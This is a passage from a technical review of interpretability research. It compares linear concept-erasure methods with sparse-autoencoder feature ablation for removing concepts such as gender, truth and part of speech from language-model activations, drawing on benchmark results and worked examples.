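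For any two-valued label, removing a single direction can stop linear probes from recovering the label, however widely the model spreads the information. Cho and colleagues take the R-LACE result as evidence that the deleted direction is necessary for detecting correctness, but they acknowledge that success with one direction cannot distinguish a one-dimensional mechanism from an eight-dimensional one.

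To count dimensions, they used partial least squares, which picks out directions that covary strongly with the label, and trained probes on the first few. On GPT-2, probes scored 0.718 with one direction, 0.758 with three and 0.621 with 32. For all 11 models tested, probes did best with two to eight. An edit may need to delete fewer directions than the number that help a probe. The first direction is the covariance with the label, and the later ones may help only by cancelling noise in the first, as x₂ did in the four-point data.

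They also ran DAS on five models and concluded that correctness has at most five causal dimensions. However, they swapped parts of stored activations and checked whether a classifier's prediction flipped, so the result is not an upper bound on how many dimensions the language model itself uses. The scores also hardly varied with the number of dimensions. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.943 with one and 0.944 with three.

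A single direction learned from one dataset may also fail on another. The correctness directions for TruthfulQA and HaluEval, another question-answering dataset, had a cosine similarity of only 0.08. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored below chance on HaluEval, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Removing correctness from both datasets would probably take at least two directions, which the formula for separate groups allows.

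### Splitting and absorption

SAE features have no comparable minimum, because SAEs are trained without labels. The consequences are easy to see with the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known. Chanin and colleagues searched for first-letter features in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B.

An SAE can divide a single letter between several features, which is known as feature splitting. In one SAE at layer 0, feature 7112 was active on tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and feature 7657 on tokens beginning with a capital "L". One test for splitting adds features one at a time to a small classifier and checks whether its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rises by more than 0.03. Splitting increases the number of features to ablate, but this is manageable because each one is easy to recognise.

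Absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE at layer 3, feature 6510 looked like a detector for words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", where feature 1085, which responds to "short" and its variants, was active instead. Feature 1085's decoder direction had only about a fifth of feature 6510's alignment with a probe for the letter S, but its activation on "short" was about five times as strong as feature 6510's normal activation. It therefore contributed about as much of the first-letter direction as feature 6510 normally did.

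Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When Chanin and colleagues projected the probe's direction out of the feature before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect. Feature 1085, the more specific feature, therefore represented the first letter of "short" in place of the general feature, 6510. Ablating feature 6510 alone would leave that information intact, and ablating feature 1085 as well would remove it along with whatever else feature 1085 represents about the word.

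Training favours this arrangement because it penalises feature activity. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Two separate features represent the word "short" with a total strength of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same vector with a strength of about 1.41, and only one feature is active. The SAE therefore lowers its penalty by merging the directions and keeping the general feature inactive on that word. In a toy model, Chanin and colleagues saw this happen as soon as one direction occurred only alongside another. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered each of them.

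Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. An audit by kubadvorak, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, found that in SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, about 13% of first-letter cases were absorbed when 22 features were active on an average token, but only 1% when 445 were. These are percentages of the tokens that a linear probe classifies correctly.

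A concept can be spread across several features even when the measured absorption rate is low. The absorption test counts a case only when the main features are inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. Using this test on whether a word has a capital letter, kubadvorak found no absorption in 727 candidate tokens. A second metric, which measures each feature's contribution along a probe direction, flagged 12%, compared with 3% for random directions. One explanation is that several features represent capitalisation together, so none dominates.

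### Hedging

Widening the dictionary increases absorption, but narrowing it causes a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies SAEs with fewer entries than there are directions in their data. If two directions tend to occur together, a feature that should represent only one of them also includes some of the other, because reconstructing both imperfectly gives a lower error than reconstructing one perfectly. If they tend to occur apart, the feature includes a negative amount of the other.

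In one toy experiment, the SAE had a single feature and the data had two directions, the second of which occurred only alongside the first. The feature learned a mixture with about a quarter as much of the second direction as of the first. Suppose a and b are perpendicular directions, such a feature points along a + 0.25b, and the encoder measures its strength by the dot product. On a text that contains only one unit of a, ablating the feature leaves 0.06a − 0.24b. The edit removes most of a but also adds a negative amount of b, which the text did not contain.

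*Feature Hedging* estimates hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 new features to a trained dictionary and measuring how far the old decoder directions shift along the new ones. The estimate fell steeply as dictionaries grew from 128 entries to 65,536, but never reached zero. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their smaller nested parts behave like narrow SAEs and hedge more. So neither a wider nor a narrower dictionary reliably gives each concept its own feature.

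### Concepts with more than one dimension

A concept that fills a plane, such as the circle of weekdays, raises another problem. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that representing it can take far more dictionary entries than it has dimensions. Suppose that the concept has d dimensions and its vectors have length t, and that the SAE may use at most k directions for each vector. If k is less than d, reconstructing every vector to within a distance ε takes at least

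C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions, where C here is a constant that depends on d, k and the spread of the vectors.

A circle shows why, because if each vector may use only one direction, a line through the centre approximates only the points close to it. Keeping the error within 10% of the radius takes 16 lines, and keeping it within 1% takes 158. In three dimensions, making the error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many lines. For a fixed k (the number of directions each vector may use) and a fixed small error, the lower bound on the total number of directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

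The bound applies only when k < d, because an SAE that can combine d directions can represent every vector exactly using a basis of d of them. The GPT-2 SAEs in the paper used about 120 features per token. Those features also have to represent other concepts, but the theorem doesn't imply that an SAE with so many active features must fragment a two-dimensional circle.

The second result in the paper explains why fragmentation may happen anyway when training penalises the sum of the feature strengths (the L1 penalty). If a vector of length 1 lies diagonally between two basis directions, the strengths needed to build it from both sum to 1.41, but a single extra feature along the diagonal needs a strength of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any such extra direction lowers the expected loss, even though the basis already spans the space. The proof assumes idealised conditions, with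 vectors spread evenly over a sphere and a moderate penalty. The same reduction in the L1 penalty drives absorption. The proof does not cover TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

An experiment with artificial data suggests that TopK SAEs, too, can split a concept across many features when few features can be active at once. The researchers counted how many features accounted for 90% of the contributions to a known subspace. For 16-dimensional concepts, halving the number of active features from 64 to 32 raised the count from about 32 to 647. For four-dimensional concepts, the count stayed near 8. Reconstruction also got worse with 32 active features, so the counts in that setting partly reflect a poorer fit to the data.

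Dalili and Mahdavi propose an SAE called SASA, whose dictionary entries are small subspaces instead of single directions. In Mistral-7B, they selected 77 features from an ordinary SAE, but only 8 groups from SASA, for their response to the names of months. In GPT-2, first-letter features failed to activate and another feature activated in their place in 8.7% of cases with SASA, compared with 21.4% for the best ordinary SAE. SASA's reconstructions preserved slightly less of the model's performance, and its groups were somewhat harder to describe in words.

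A group also provides a subspace to project out. When the prompt called for the name of a month, Mistral-7B gave month names a total probability of 86.1%. Projecting out the selected group's subspace lowered this to 40.9%, while projecting out a control group's subspace left it at 84.7% or higher. The months in the selected group form a complete ring in calendar order, but the model could still name a month fairly often without it. Removing a group that captures a concept's shape therefore may not remove the concept.

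### A part of the activation that resists sparse features

Sparse features may be a poor fit for some of the information in an activation. Many SAEs contain dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens and are often hard to interpret. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense features tend to come in pairs with opposite directions. When the researchers ablated the subspace of these features and retrained SAEs, the new SAEs learned fewer dense features, which suggests that the density comes from the residual stream itself rather than from SAE training. Some of the dense features tracked a token's position or part of speech.

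*Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (Deng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposed adding a 24-dimensional linear channel alongside an SAE's sparse dictionary, so that the dictionary had to reconstruct only what the channel did not. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this cut the number of dense features by up to 84%.

They then compared removing the 24-dimensional part with ablating features of ordinary SAEs. A classifier could identify the topic of questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 98.7% accuracy. Ablating 2,048 features associated with topic barely changed that accuracy, but removing the 24-dimensional part reduced it to chance. Similarly, Kiepura and colleagues found that two directions of high variance in document embeddings held nearly all the linear differences between languages.

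The comparison is better evidence that feature ablation can fail than that 24 directions isolate topic. Removing the 24-dimensional dense part raised the next-token loss 7.5-fold, so it damaged much more than topic. Ablating the 787 features best aligned with that part raised the loss 2.9-fold, and deleting the 24 directions of greatest variance raised it 2.8-fold. Deng and colleagues describe those 24 directions as geometrically almost identical to the dense part, yet removing them raised the loss far less.

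### Changing the dictionary

SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn different features, so a list of features to ablate in one SAE may not carry over to another. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each setting, Li trained five SAEs and sampled 128 features from each. Each sampled feature was then matched to the feature with the best-fitting direction in each of the other four SAEs, under a one-to-one pairing, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

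Li then ablated each feature and, separately, its match, and compared how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from ablating the original feature. Because the second SAE might have split a feature into several, Li also tried replacing it with up to eight features chosen to reproduce its contribution, and with a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE.

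| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs passing with one match | With up to eight features | With all features, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 | 304 | 345 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 | 1,058 | 1,104 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,038 | 1,042 | 1,103 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 | 1,795 | 1,852 |

Between 12% and 70% of the single matches passed. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, so the passes were not artifacts of the test. Allowing eight features instead of one barely raised the pass rate, so most failures probably didn't come from a feature splitting into a few parts. Halving the dictionary at layer 11 of DINOv2 raised the number of passes from 1,038 to 1,790, although Li had used the larger dictionary to design the test.

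These results concern single features in image models. The original list of features does not carry over reliably to the second SAE, but in a language model a researcher could select a new set from that SAE, which might remove the whole concept even if no single feature had a counterpart.

Even within one dictionary, the features active for a concept can change with the wording. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the features active on a noun before and after adding adjectives, as in "shovel" and "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active for "shovel" should mostly stay active. But in a small Gemma 3 model, the set of active features changed in ways that did not match the change in meaning. A list of features to ablate that is based on plain sentences may therefore miss features that matter in longer descriptions.

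For language models, the best evidence on which conclusions hold when the SAE changes comes from the arbitrary-word task of Hoang and colleagues. The number of selected features and the size of the effect varied across their three SAEs, but in all three the selected features mattered more than equally active random ones.

The warning against relying on one well-labelled feature applies across SAEs, because first-letter absorption appeared in SAEs of several designs and in three families of language model. The tendency of sparser SAEs to absorb more also holds across SAEs, at least for first letters. The minimum of C − 1 directions does not depend on the SAE, because its proof does not use one, though new labels or new data can change it. A claim that a concept takes nine features applies only to a particular SAE and selection rule, so anyone who retrains the SAE has to choose the features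 again.

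## Which method removes more in direct comparisons

To learn which method removes more of a concept, researchers have to apply both to the same activations and measure what changes, because counting features and directions isn't enough. Some of these experiments remove the concept. Others swap it, replacing its value in one text with its value from another, or steer it by pushing activations towards it. A successful swap shows that the chosen directions or features carry enough of the concept to change the output, but deleting them could still leave some of the concept behind.

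### Removing truth from Gemma

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested removal in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model sets of short statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, with half of the sets negated. The model had to reply "True" or "False" and was told to answer incorrectly. They edited the residual stream at layer 20, where one direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

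Tiwari and colleagues call this direction a probe, but they found it by predicting the activations from the labels (whether the statement was true and whether it was negated). That makes it close to a difference of means, so removing it should remove much more linearly readable information than removing the direction given by an ordinary probe's weights.

For feature ablation they used an SAE with 16,384 features and subtracted the contributions of 16 at a time, leaving the reconstruction error in place. They chose the 16 in several ways:

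- **Alignment with the probe.** The features with the largest |w·dᵢ|, where w is the truth direction and dᵢ the feature's decoder direction.
- **Gradient.** The features for which a small change in strength would most affect the model's preference for "True" over "False".
- **Shared.** Features that rank highly on both lists.
- **Activation-aware.** Features that contribute most to the probe's reading, taking into account how active they are.

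The table shows how often each edit changed the model's answer, averaged over five runs of 600 statements.

| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 activation-aware features | 17.6% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

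The activation-aware and gradient figures come from a separate set of runs, in which the most aligned features changed 6.1% of answers.

The activation-aware method uses each feature's contribution to the probe's reading, which is the feature's strength times its alignment with the probe, fᵢ(w·dᵢ). A feature with an alignment of 0.5 and a strength of 0.1 adds 0.05, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and a strength of 10 adds 1. Tiwari and colleagues gave every feature a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights until the weighted contributions reproduced the probe's reading, with a penalty on the total weight. They then ablated the 16 features with the highest weights. Only three of these were also among the 16 most aligned with the probe.

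With this selection, feature ablation changed about as many answers as deleting the direction. But the weights were fitted to the full set of activations, so the result may be somewhat inflated. On statements not used for the selection, ablating 28 of the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that ranked highly only on probe alignment and 1.0% for random features.

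The size of the edit does not explain the differences. Ablating the shared features changed nearly twice as many answers as ablating the most aligned ones, even though the shared features accounted for only 5.7% of the activation's length and the most aligned ones for 13.9%. The random control is less informative because, as in SHIFT, most randomly chosen features are inactive on any given text.

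### What a changed answer measures

In one run on 800 statements, ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these features supply evidence for "True", which the ablation removes. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so an edit that weakened a general preference for answering "True" would also produce this pattern, without removing any information about which statements were true.

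Both edits could have this effect. Subtracting a feature's whole contribution removes its average as well as its variation, and an orthogonal projection does the same to the coordinate along the truth direction. Setting the feature or coordinate to its average instead would keep a constant preference for "True", so any answers that still changed would be better evidence that the model had lost information about truth.

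It is also hard to tell how much of the concept was removed by ablating larger sets of features. Ablating 54 shared features changed 26.9% of answers and ablating 96 changed 31%, compared with 18.1% for removing the whole direction. Those features may carry information about truth that lies outside the direction, or something else that affects the answer, and counting changed answers can't distinguish between the two.

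When Tiwari and colleagues ablated all 126 shared features, the rate fell to 10%, because the extra features, which were the lowest ranked, had the opposite effect on the answer. Suppose that "True" leads "False" by 2 units, and that one feature adds 3 units to the lead while another subtracts 2. Ablating only the first puts "True" behind by 1, which changes the answer. Ablating both leaves "True" ahead by 1, so the answer stays the same even though the edit removed more. The model's average margin followed this pattern, falling from 2.28 to 0.10 at 96 features and then rising to 1.87 at 126. The margin's average absolute size stayed between 1.7 and 2.8, so the model still answered confidently.

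The methods rank differently by how much they change the probe's reading. Projecting out the direction sets the reading to zero by construction, whereas ablating the activation-aware features changed it by 40%, the most aligned features by 16% and the shared features by 5%. By this measure, projecting out the direction removed far more than ablating any of these 16-feature sets, even though ablating the activation-aware set changed nearly as many answers. Neither measure shows whether a new probe could still find truth in the edited activations, because Tiwari and colleagues did not report fitting one. The document-embedding comparison described earlier refit its probes, but it used SAE features to choose directions to erase and did not ablate the features themselves.

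In a second case from the same paper, feature ablation failed almost completely. The concept was whether a piece of code hard-codes the answers to its visible tests, and the model was Qwen3-8B. Only 26% of the probe's reading came from the SAE's reconstruction, and the other 74% came from the reconstruction error, which ablation doesn't change. Ablating 50 features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions when it was applied to the reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it was applied to the actual activation. Projecting out the probe's direction would have removed both parts of the reading. Anyone planning to ablate features can check for this problem first by splitting the probe's reading in the same way.

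### Two benchmark tests of removal

Two widely used tests score SAEs by how well ablating their features removes a concept. Karvonen and colleagues introduced both tests, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) later included them in a larger benchmark.

The first, spurious correlation removal, automates SHIFT. With the biographies, it works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies of male professors and female nurses only.
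2. Train a probe to predict gender, and choose the n features that most affect its output.
3. Set those features to zero.
4. Test the original classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

(accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (ideal accuracy − accuracy before)

The ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the wanted concept. If accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and the ideal is 95%, the score is 20/35, or 0.57. A negative score means the ablation made the classifier less accurate. The test also uses Amazon reviews, with product category and star rating in place of occupation and gender.

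The second test, targeted probe perturbation, doesn't need two correlated labels. It takes texts that each belong to one of several classes, such as five occupations:

1. Train a separate probe for each class, to tell it from a mixture of the others.
2. For each class, choose the features that contribute most to its probe.
3. Ablate one class's features and measure the accuracy of every probe.
4. Repeat for the other classes. Subtract the average drop in the other probes' accuracy from the average drop in the accuracy of the targeted probes.

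If ablating the features for "nurse" lowers the nurse probe's accuracy from 95% to 75% and the other probes' accuracy from 95% to 92%, that class contributes the difference between the two drops, 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17. The test combines completeness and selectivity in one number.

Neither test has a subspace baseline. Karvonen and colleagues wrote that they wanted to use erasure tasks to measure progress in SAEs, and were not trying to improve on existing methods of concept erasure. Their main results compare SAEs with one another, so a good score shows that one SAE is better than another for erasing concepts, but not that ablating its features removes more than LEACE or a difference of means does.

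Such a baseline would be easy to add for spurious correlation removal. *SAEBench* already uses gender labels to choose the features, so a researcher could use the same labels to fit a projection, apply it to the activations and test the same biased classifier. For a fair comparison on targeted probe perturbation, the researcher would also have to refit the probes, because projecting out a probe's weights guarantees a large drop in that probe's accuracy even if a new probe could still recover the concept.

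### What the benchmark found

The first version of the tests ablated up to 50 features at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B. TopK SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, which set a feature to zero unless its strength passes a learned threshold, clearly beat the standard design on both tests. The best number of active features per token differed between the tests, so no single setting was best for removal in general.

Scores with and without the language-model check described earlier were highly correlated, at 0.81 for spurious correlation removal and 0.88 for targeted probe perturbation. *SAEBench* therefore chooses features only by their effect on the probe, which is faster but omits the step in SHIFT where someone reads the features.

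The March 2025 release of *SAEBench* compared seven SAE designs with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features, trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both tests with 20 to 200 features active per token, particularly with the largest dictionary. For the other designs, scores on spurious correlation removal got worse as the dictionary grew. Feature splitting and absorption would help to explain this, because if a larger dictionary spreads gender over more features, ablating the same number removes less of it.

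The benchmark also included SAEs trained on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights. SAEs trained on the real model generally scored much higher, but not on targeted probe perturbation. Karvonen and colleagues warn against directly comparing the two models' scores on this test, because the random model's probes started from much lower accuracy. Even so, a good score on this test is weak evidence that the features match concepts the model has learned. Activations in a random network still depend on the words in the text, and that may be enough for an SAE to find features that affect one class's probe more than another's.

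### One change to the SAE, two different results

*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) changed what SAEs learn, and the two tests gave different results. Much of a layer's activation is carried forward from earlier layers, so SAEs trained separately at several layers learn the same information repeatedly. ReSAE first fits an affine map that predicts a later layer's activation from an earlier one, then trains the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict.

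ReSAE mostly scored higher than an ordinary SAE on targeted probe perturbation. In Gemma-2-9B, with features ablated separately at each of seven layers, ReSAE scored 0.252 and the ordinary SAE scored 0.220. When the same total number of features was spread across all the layers, the two were about equal, at 0.118 and 0.121. In Pythia-1.4B, ReSAE scored higher except with the least sparse SAEs, where the two were nearly tied.

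Removing spurious correlations in Pythia-1.4B gave the opposite result. In the table, "overall" means ablating n features in total across four layers, and "per layer" means ablating n features at each layer. The columns differ in how many features are active per token, and each score is an average over several values of n.

| SAE and ablation | 40 active | 80 active | 160 active | 320 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
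| Ordinary SAE, overall | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| ReSAE, overall | 0.032 | 0.002 | −0.022 | −0.007 |
| Ordinary SAE, per layer | 0.028 | 0.007 | −0.013 | −0.043 |
| ReSAE, per layer | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.124 | −0.077 |

Poduval and colleagues suggest that ablating ReSAE's features at several layers also removes information the classifier needs. In targeted probe perturbation, damage to other concepts lowers the score, but a large drop in the target probe's accuracy can offset it. In spurious correlation removal, the same damage directly lowers the accuracy that the ablation is meant to raise.

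All of these scores are strikingly low. The best ordinary SAE achieved less than 5% of the possible improvement, and half of the 16 scores in the table are below zero. On the same scale, SHIFT's result for Pythia-70M without retraining would be about 0.86. The results are not directly comparable, because SHIFT used a different model, edited many more parts of it and relied on a person to choose the features. But the gap shows that claims about feature ablation can depend heavily on the procedure used. Poduval and colleagues, too, compared only SAEs.

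### Swapping a concept instead of removing it

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that analyse a model's internal workings, compares SAE features with learned subspaces, but its experiments test swapping rather than removal. The researchers specify a variable that the model might use, copy its supposed value from one input into another, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

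One task uses facts about cities. If the swap copies only the country from Tokyo to Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. Half of the questions are about the swapped attribute and half are about another one, so a method that changes everything about the city gets about half right. In other tasks, the method has to find where the model represents the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, or whether an addition carries a one.

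Distributed alignment search (DAS) learned a subspace for each variable. For the other methods, Mueller and colleagues learned a mask that selected which of the activation's ordinary coordinates (which they call neurons), principal components or SAE features to swap. The last column below is for swapping the entire activation. The figures are percentages of correct outputs in Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers.

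| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| City's country | 57 | 53 | 47 | 49 | 49 |
| City's language | 62 | 54 | 50 | 53 | 45 |
| Answer position, simple questions | 77 | 63 | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Answer position, science questions | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| Carrying a one | 31 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 29 |

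Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. DAS averaged higher than SAE features in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and variable that included SAE features. The exception was the variable for carrying a one in Gemma, where every method performed at about chance. SAE features scored below neurons in all 16, although sometimes by only a point.

These are averages over layers, and the methods can rank differently at the best single layer. When the target was Gemma's answer to a simple multiple-choice question, swapping the whole activation at the best layer worked every time, while DAS reached 97%. This may be because the activation at that layer contains little besides the answer that affects the output. Changing one variable while leaving the others alone is a harder test.

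Defenders of SAEs can reply that DAS learns its directions from examples of the variable it is meant to find, while the SAE learned its dictionary from general text before anyone had specified the variable. Mueller and colleagues agree that the advantage of DAS is unsurprising, and treat its score as a ceiling for methods that learn without labels.

This reply doesn't explain why SAE features did worse than neurons. The masks that selected SAE features and neurons used the same supervision, and neither the dictionary nor the neurons had been fitted to the task. If the SAE had separated the model's concepts well, choosing from its features should have been easier than choosing from neurons.

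The reconstruction error may be part of the reason. When Mueller and colleagues swapped SAE features, they kept the error from the original input. If that error contains some of the information about the country, an activation for Paris with Tokyo's features still partly encodes "France". Swapping neurons leaves no such error behind. Feature ablation also keeps the error, so it could leave part of a concept behind in the same way. Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for the best training settings, so the size of each gap is less certain than the general pattern.

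*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two extensions of DAS from a follow-up competition, both of which use nonlinear functions during training. On the city facts in Llama, the simpler one raised the three averages from 75% to 84%, from 58% to 70%, and from 63% to 72%. No team entered a new SAE method. Arad and colleagues caution that a nonlinear method that is flexible enough may find variables that the model does not contain, so these gains need further checks.

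Mueller and colleagues note that their results agree with those of AxBench, a steering benchmark on which SAEs performed poorly against simple baselines. As described earlier, better selection and labelling of features has since narrowed that gap. Neither study's results show which method removes more, because an edit can swap or steer a concept just by outweighing what is left of it, and enough may be left for a probe to detect.

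### Removing features from a puzzle solver

One removal experiment seems to favour SAE features over probe directions. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. The network is built from transformer layers but is not a language model.

On Sudoku, linear probes classified with about 88% accuracy whether the digit in a cell broke the rule for its row, column or box. Rodrigues and Kang projected out the probes' directions and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. They found little difference, and neither edit did much harm. The same was true for mazes.

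They then trained an SAE with 2,048 features and set the most active ones to zero. This did more damage than deleting probe directions, but zeroing random features usually did just as much. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of Sudoku cells filled in correctly.

| Features set to zero | Most active | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −3.08 | −2.13 |
| 32 | −12.12 | −12.37 |
| 50 | −3.63 | −3.42 |
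| 64 | −3.92 | −4.44 |

Only the difference at 16 features was statistically clear. On mazes and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, ablating the 50 most active features also had a similar effect to ablating 50 random ones. The share of valid maze paths fell by 2.99 and 3.35 points, respectively, and ARC-AGI-2 accuracy rose slightly in both cases. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the network spreads its computation across the whole state and does not depend on a small set of features.

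The dictionary's activation rates are a reason to doubt that conclusion. Of its 2,048 features, 704 were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. A random set of 50 would therefore contain about 44 features that are almost never active. It is surprising that zeroing such a set does as much harm as zeroing the 50 most active features.

The SAE's reconstruction error could explain the accuracy loss. Rodrigues and Kang describe encoding the state, zeroing the chosen features and passing on the decoded result, with no step that adds the error back. If there was no such step, every ablation also replaced the state with an imperfect copy, which would do the same damage whichever features they chose. This fits the results for a version of the network trained with a different gradient method, where accuracy fell by 29.64 points with the top 50 features ablated and by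 29.63 with a random 50. Reconstruction error alone would not explain why both columns in the table jump at 32 features, and neither would the choice of features. Running the network on the unedited reconstruction would show how much of the loss comes from the SAE.

The comparison also uses a weak version of each method. Rodrigues and Kang ranked features by how active they were, not by whether they tracked broken rules, so the top features may have been unrelated to the concepts the probes detected. They also removed the directions given by the probes' weights, which can leave much of a concept linearly readable. A fairer test would remove the difference-of-means direction for each rule and ablate the features whose activity best predicts whether the rule is broken, with the reconstruction error added back.

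## Side effects on other behaviour

Removing gender from a classifier's activations is of little use if the classifier can no longer tell nurses from surgeons. Such damage can have three causes, and each needs a different remedy.

### Three sources of damage

One source is a second concept that is correlated with the target. Suppose that describing a woman instead of a man adds the vector g to an activation, and describing a nurse instead of a surgeon adds the vector o. If 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses, the difference between the average activations of women and men is

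g + (0.9 − 0.1)o = g + 0.8o

Projecting out this direction also removes part of the occupation direction o, even if o is perpendicular to the gender direction g. If g and o both have length one, the difference between a nurse and a surgeon shrinks to 78% of its original length. If the same share of women and men in the data were nurses, the difference between women and men would be g alone, and removing it would leave occupation intact. Balancing the data in this way can therefore prevent the damage.

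Balanced data does not help when two concepts share directions inside the model. If g and o overlap, as d₁ and d₂ did in the earlier three-number example, deleting g also deletes the part of o that lies along g.

The remaining source of side effects is an activation outside the range that later layers normally receive. Suppose a coordinate is about 8 for men and 12 for women. Setting it to either 10 or 0 for everyone removes the difference. But 10 is within the coordinate's usual range, while later layers never received a value like 0 in training, so their outputs may change in ways unrelated to gender.

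Almost any edit makes predictions somewhat worse, so researchers need a matched random control, which is hard to construct. Deleting k random directions out of d removes k/d of the variance on average, while k directions chosen for a concept may contain far more, so a control with the same number of directions can be a much smaller edit. The control also cannot reveal damage to a concept correlated with the removed one, such as occupation, which researchers must test separately.

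### Part of speech, erased at every layer

The best-known experiment with such a control is in *LEACE* (2023), which tested how much seven language models rely on part of speech. An automatic tagger labelled the words in about four million tokens of text similar to each model family's training data. The researchers then applied LEACE to the input of every layer, fitting the maps from the first layer up, a procedure they call concept scrubbing.

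They compared it with erasing a random subspace of equal rank at every layer, and with SAL (spectral attribute removal), which extends the difference-of-means projection to concepts with several values. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token from its overall frequency, without using the context.

| Model | Unedited | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
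|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing part of speech more than doubled the loss in every model, while erasing random directions barely changed it. But the random erasure was probably a much smaller edit. Part of speech takes up about 17 directions, and 17 random directions out of LLaMA 7B's 4,096 contain only about 0.4% of the variance on average.

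The comparison between LEACE and SAL is more informative because both edits guarantee that no linear probe can recover part of speech from the data used for fitting. LEACE raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 1.04 bits and SAL raised it by 2.55, and the additional 1.51 bits are hard to attribute to removing part of speech. SAL ignores correlations between coordinates. It also has no constant term, so it sets the deleted coordinates to zero instead of their average, which can push activations out of range. *LEACE* points out that anyone using SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models rely on part of speech.

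The figures for LEACE may also be overestimates. In three of the four Pythia models, the loss after LEACE was higher than the loss from predicting tokens by their frequency alone. A model with no information about the context could still match that loss. Doing worse means giving high probability to wrong tokens, which suggests that some of the damage came from activations outside their usual range.

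Deleting too many directions can also lead to wrong conclusions about where a model uses a concept. *LEACE* repeated the amnesic probing test on BERT, editing one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left part of speech partly readable, while LEACE deleted 17. INLP did the most harm at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. INLP's result is weaker evidence about part of speech because it removed less of that concept and far more other information.

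Gender and occupation are correlated in the biographies, so erasing one can affect predictions of the other. Erasing gender from BERT's last layer lowered an occupation classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also narrowed the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their occupation, from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

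### Erasing syntax and keeping words

Part of speech is a broad concept, so we would expect removing it to harm a language model badly. Kumon and Yanaka (2025) tested narrower concepts in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. They trained a small transformer to translate artificially generated English sentences into Japanese, and used concept scrubbing to remove either phrase boundaries or the grammatical relations between words, such as subject and object.

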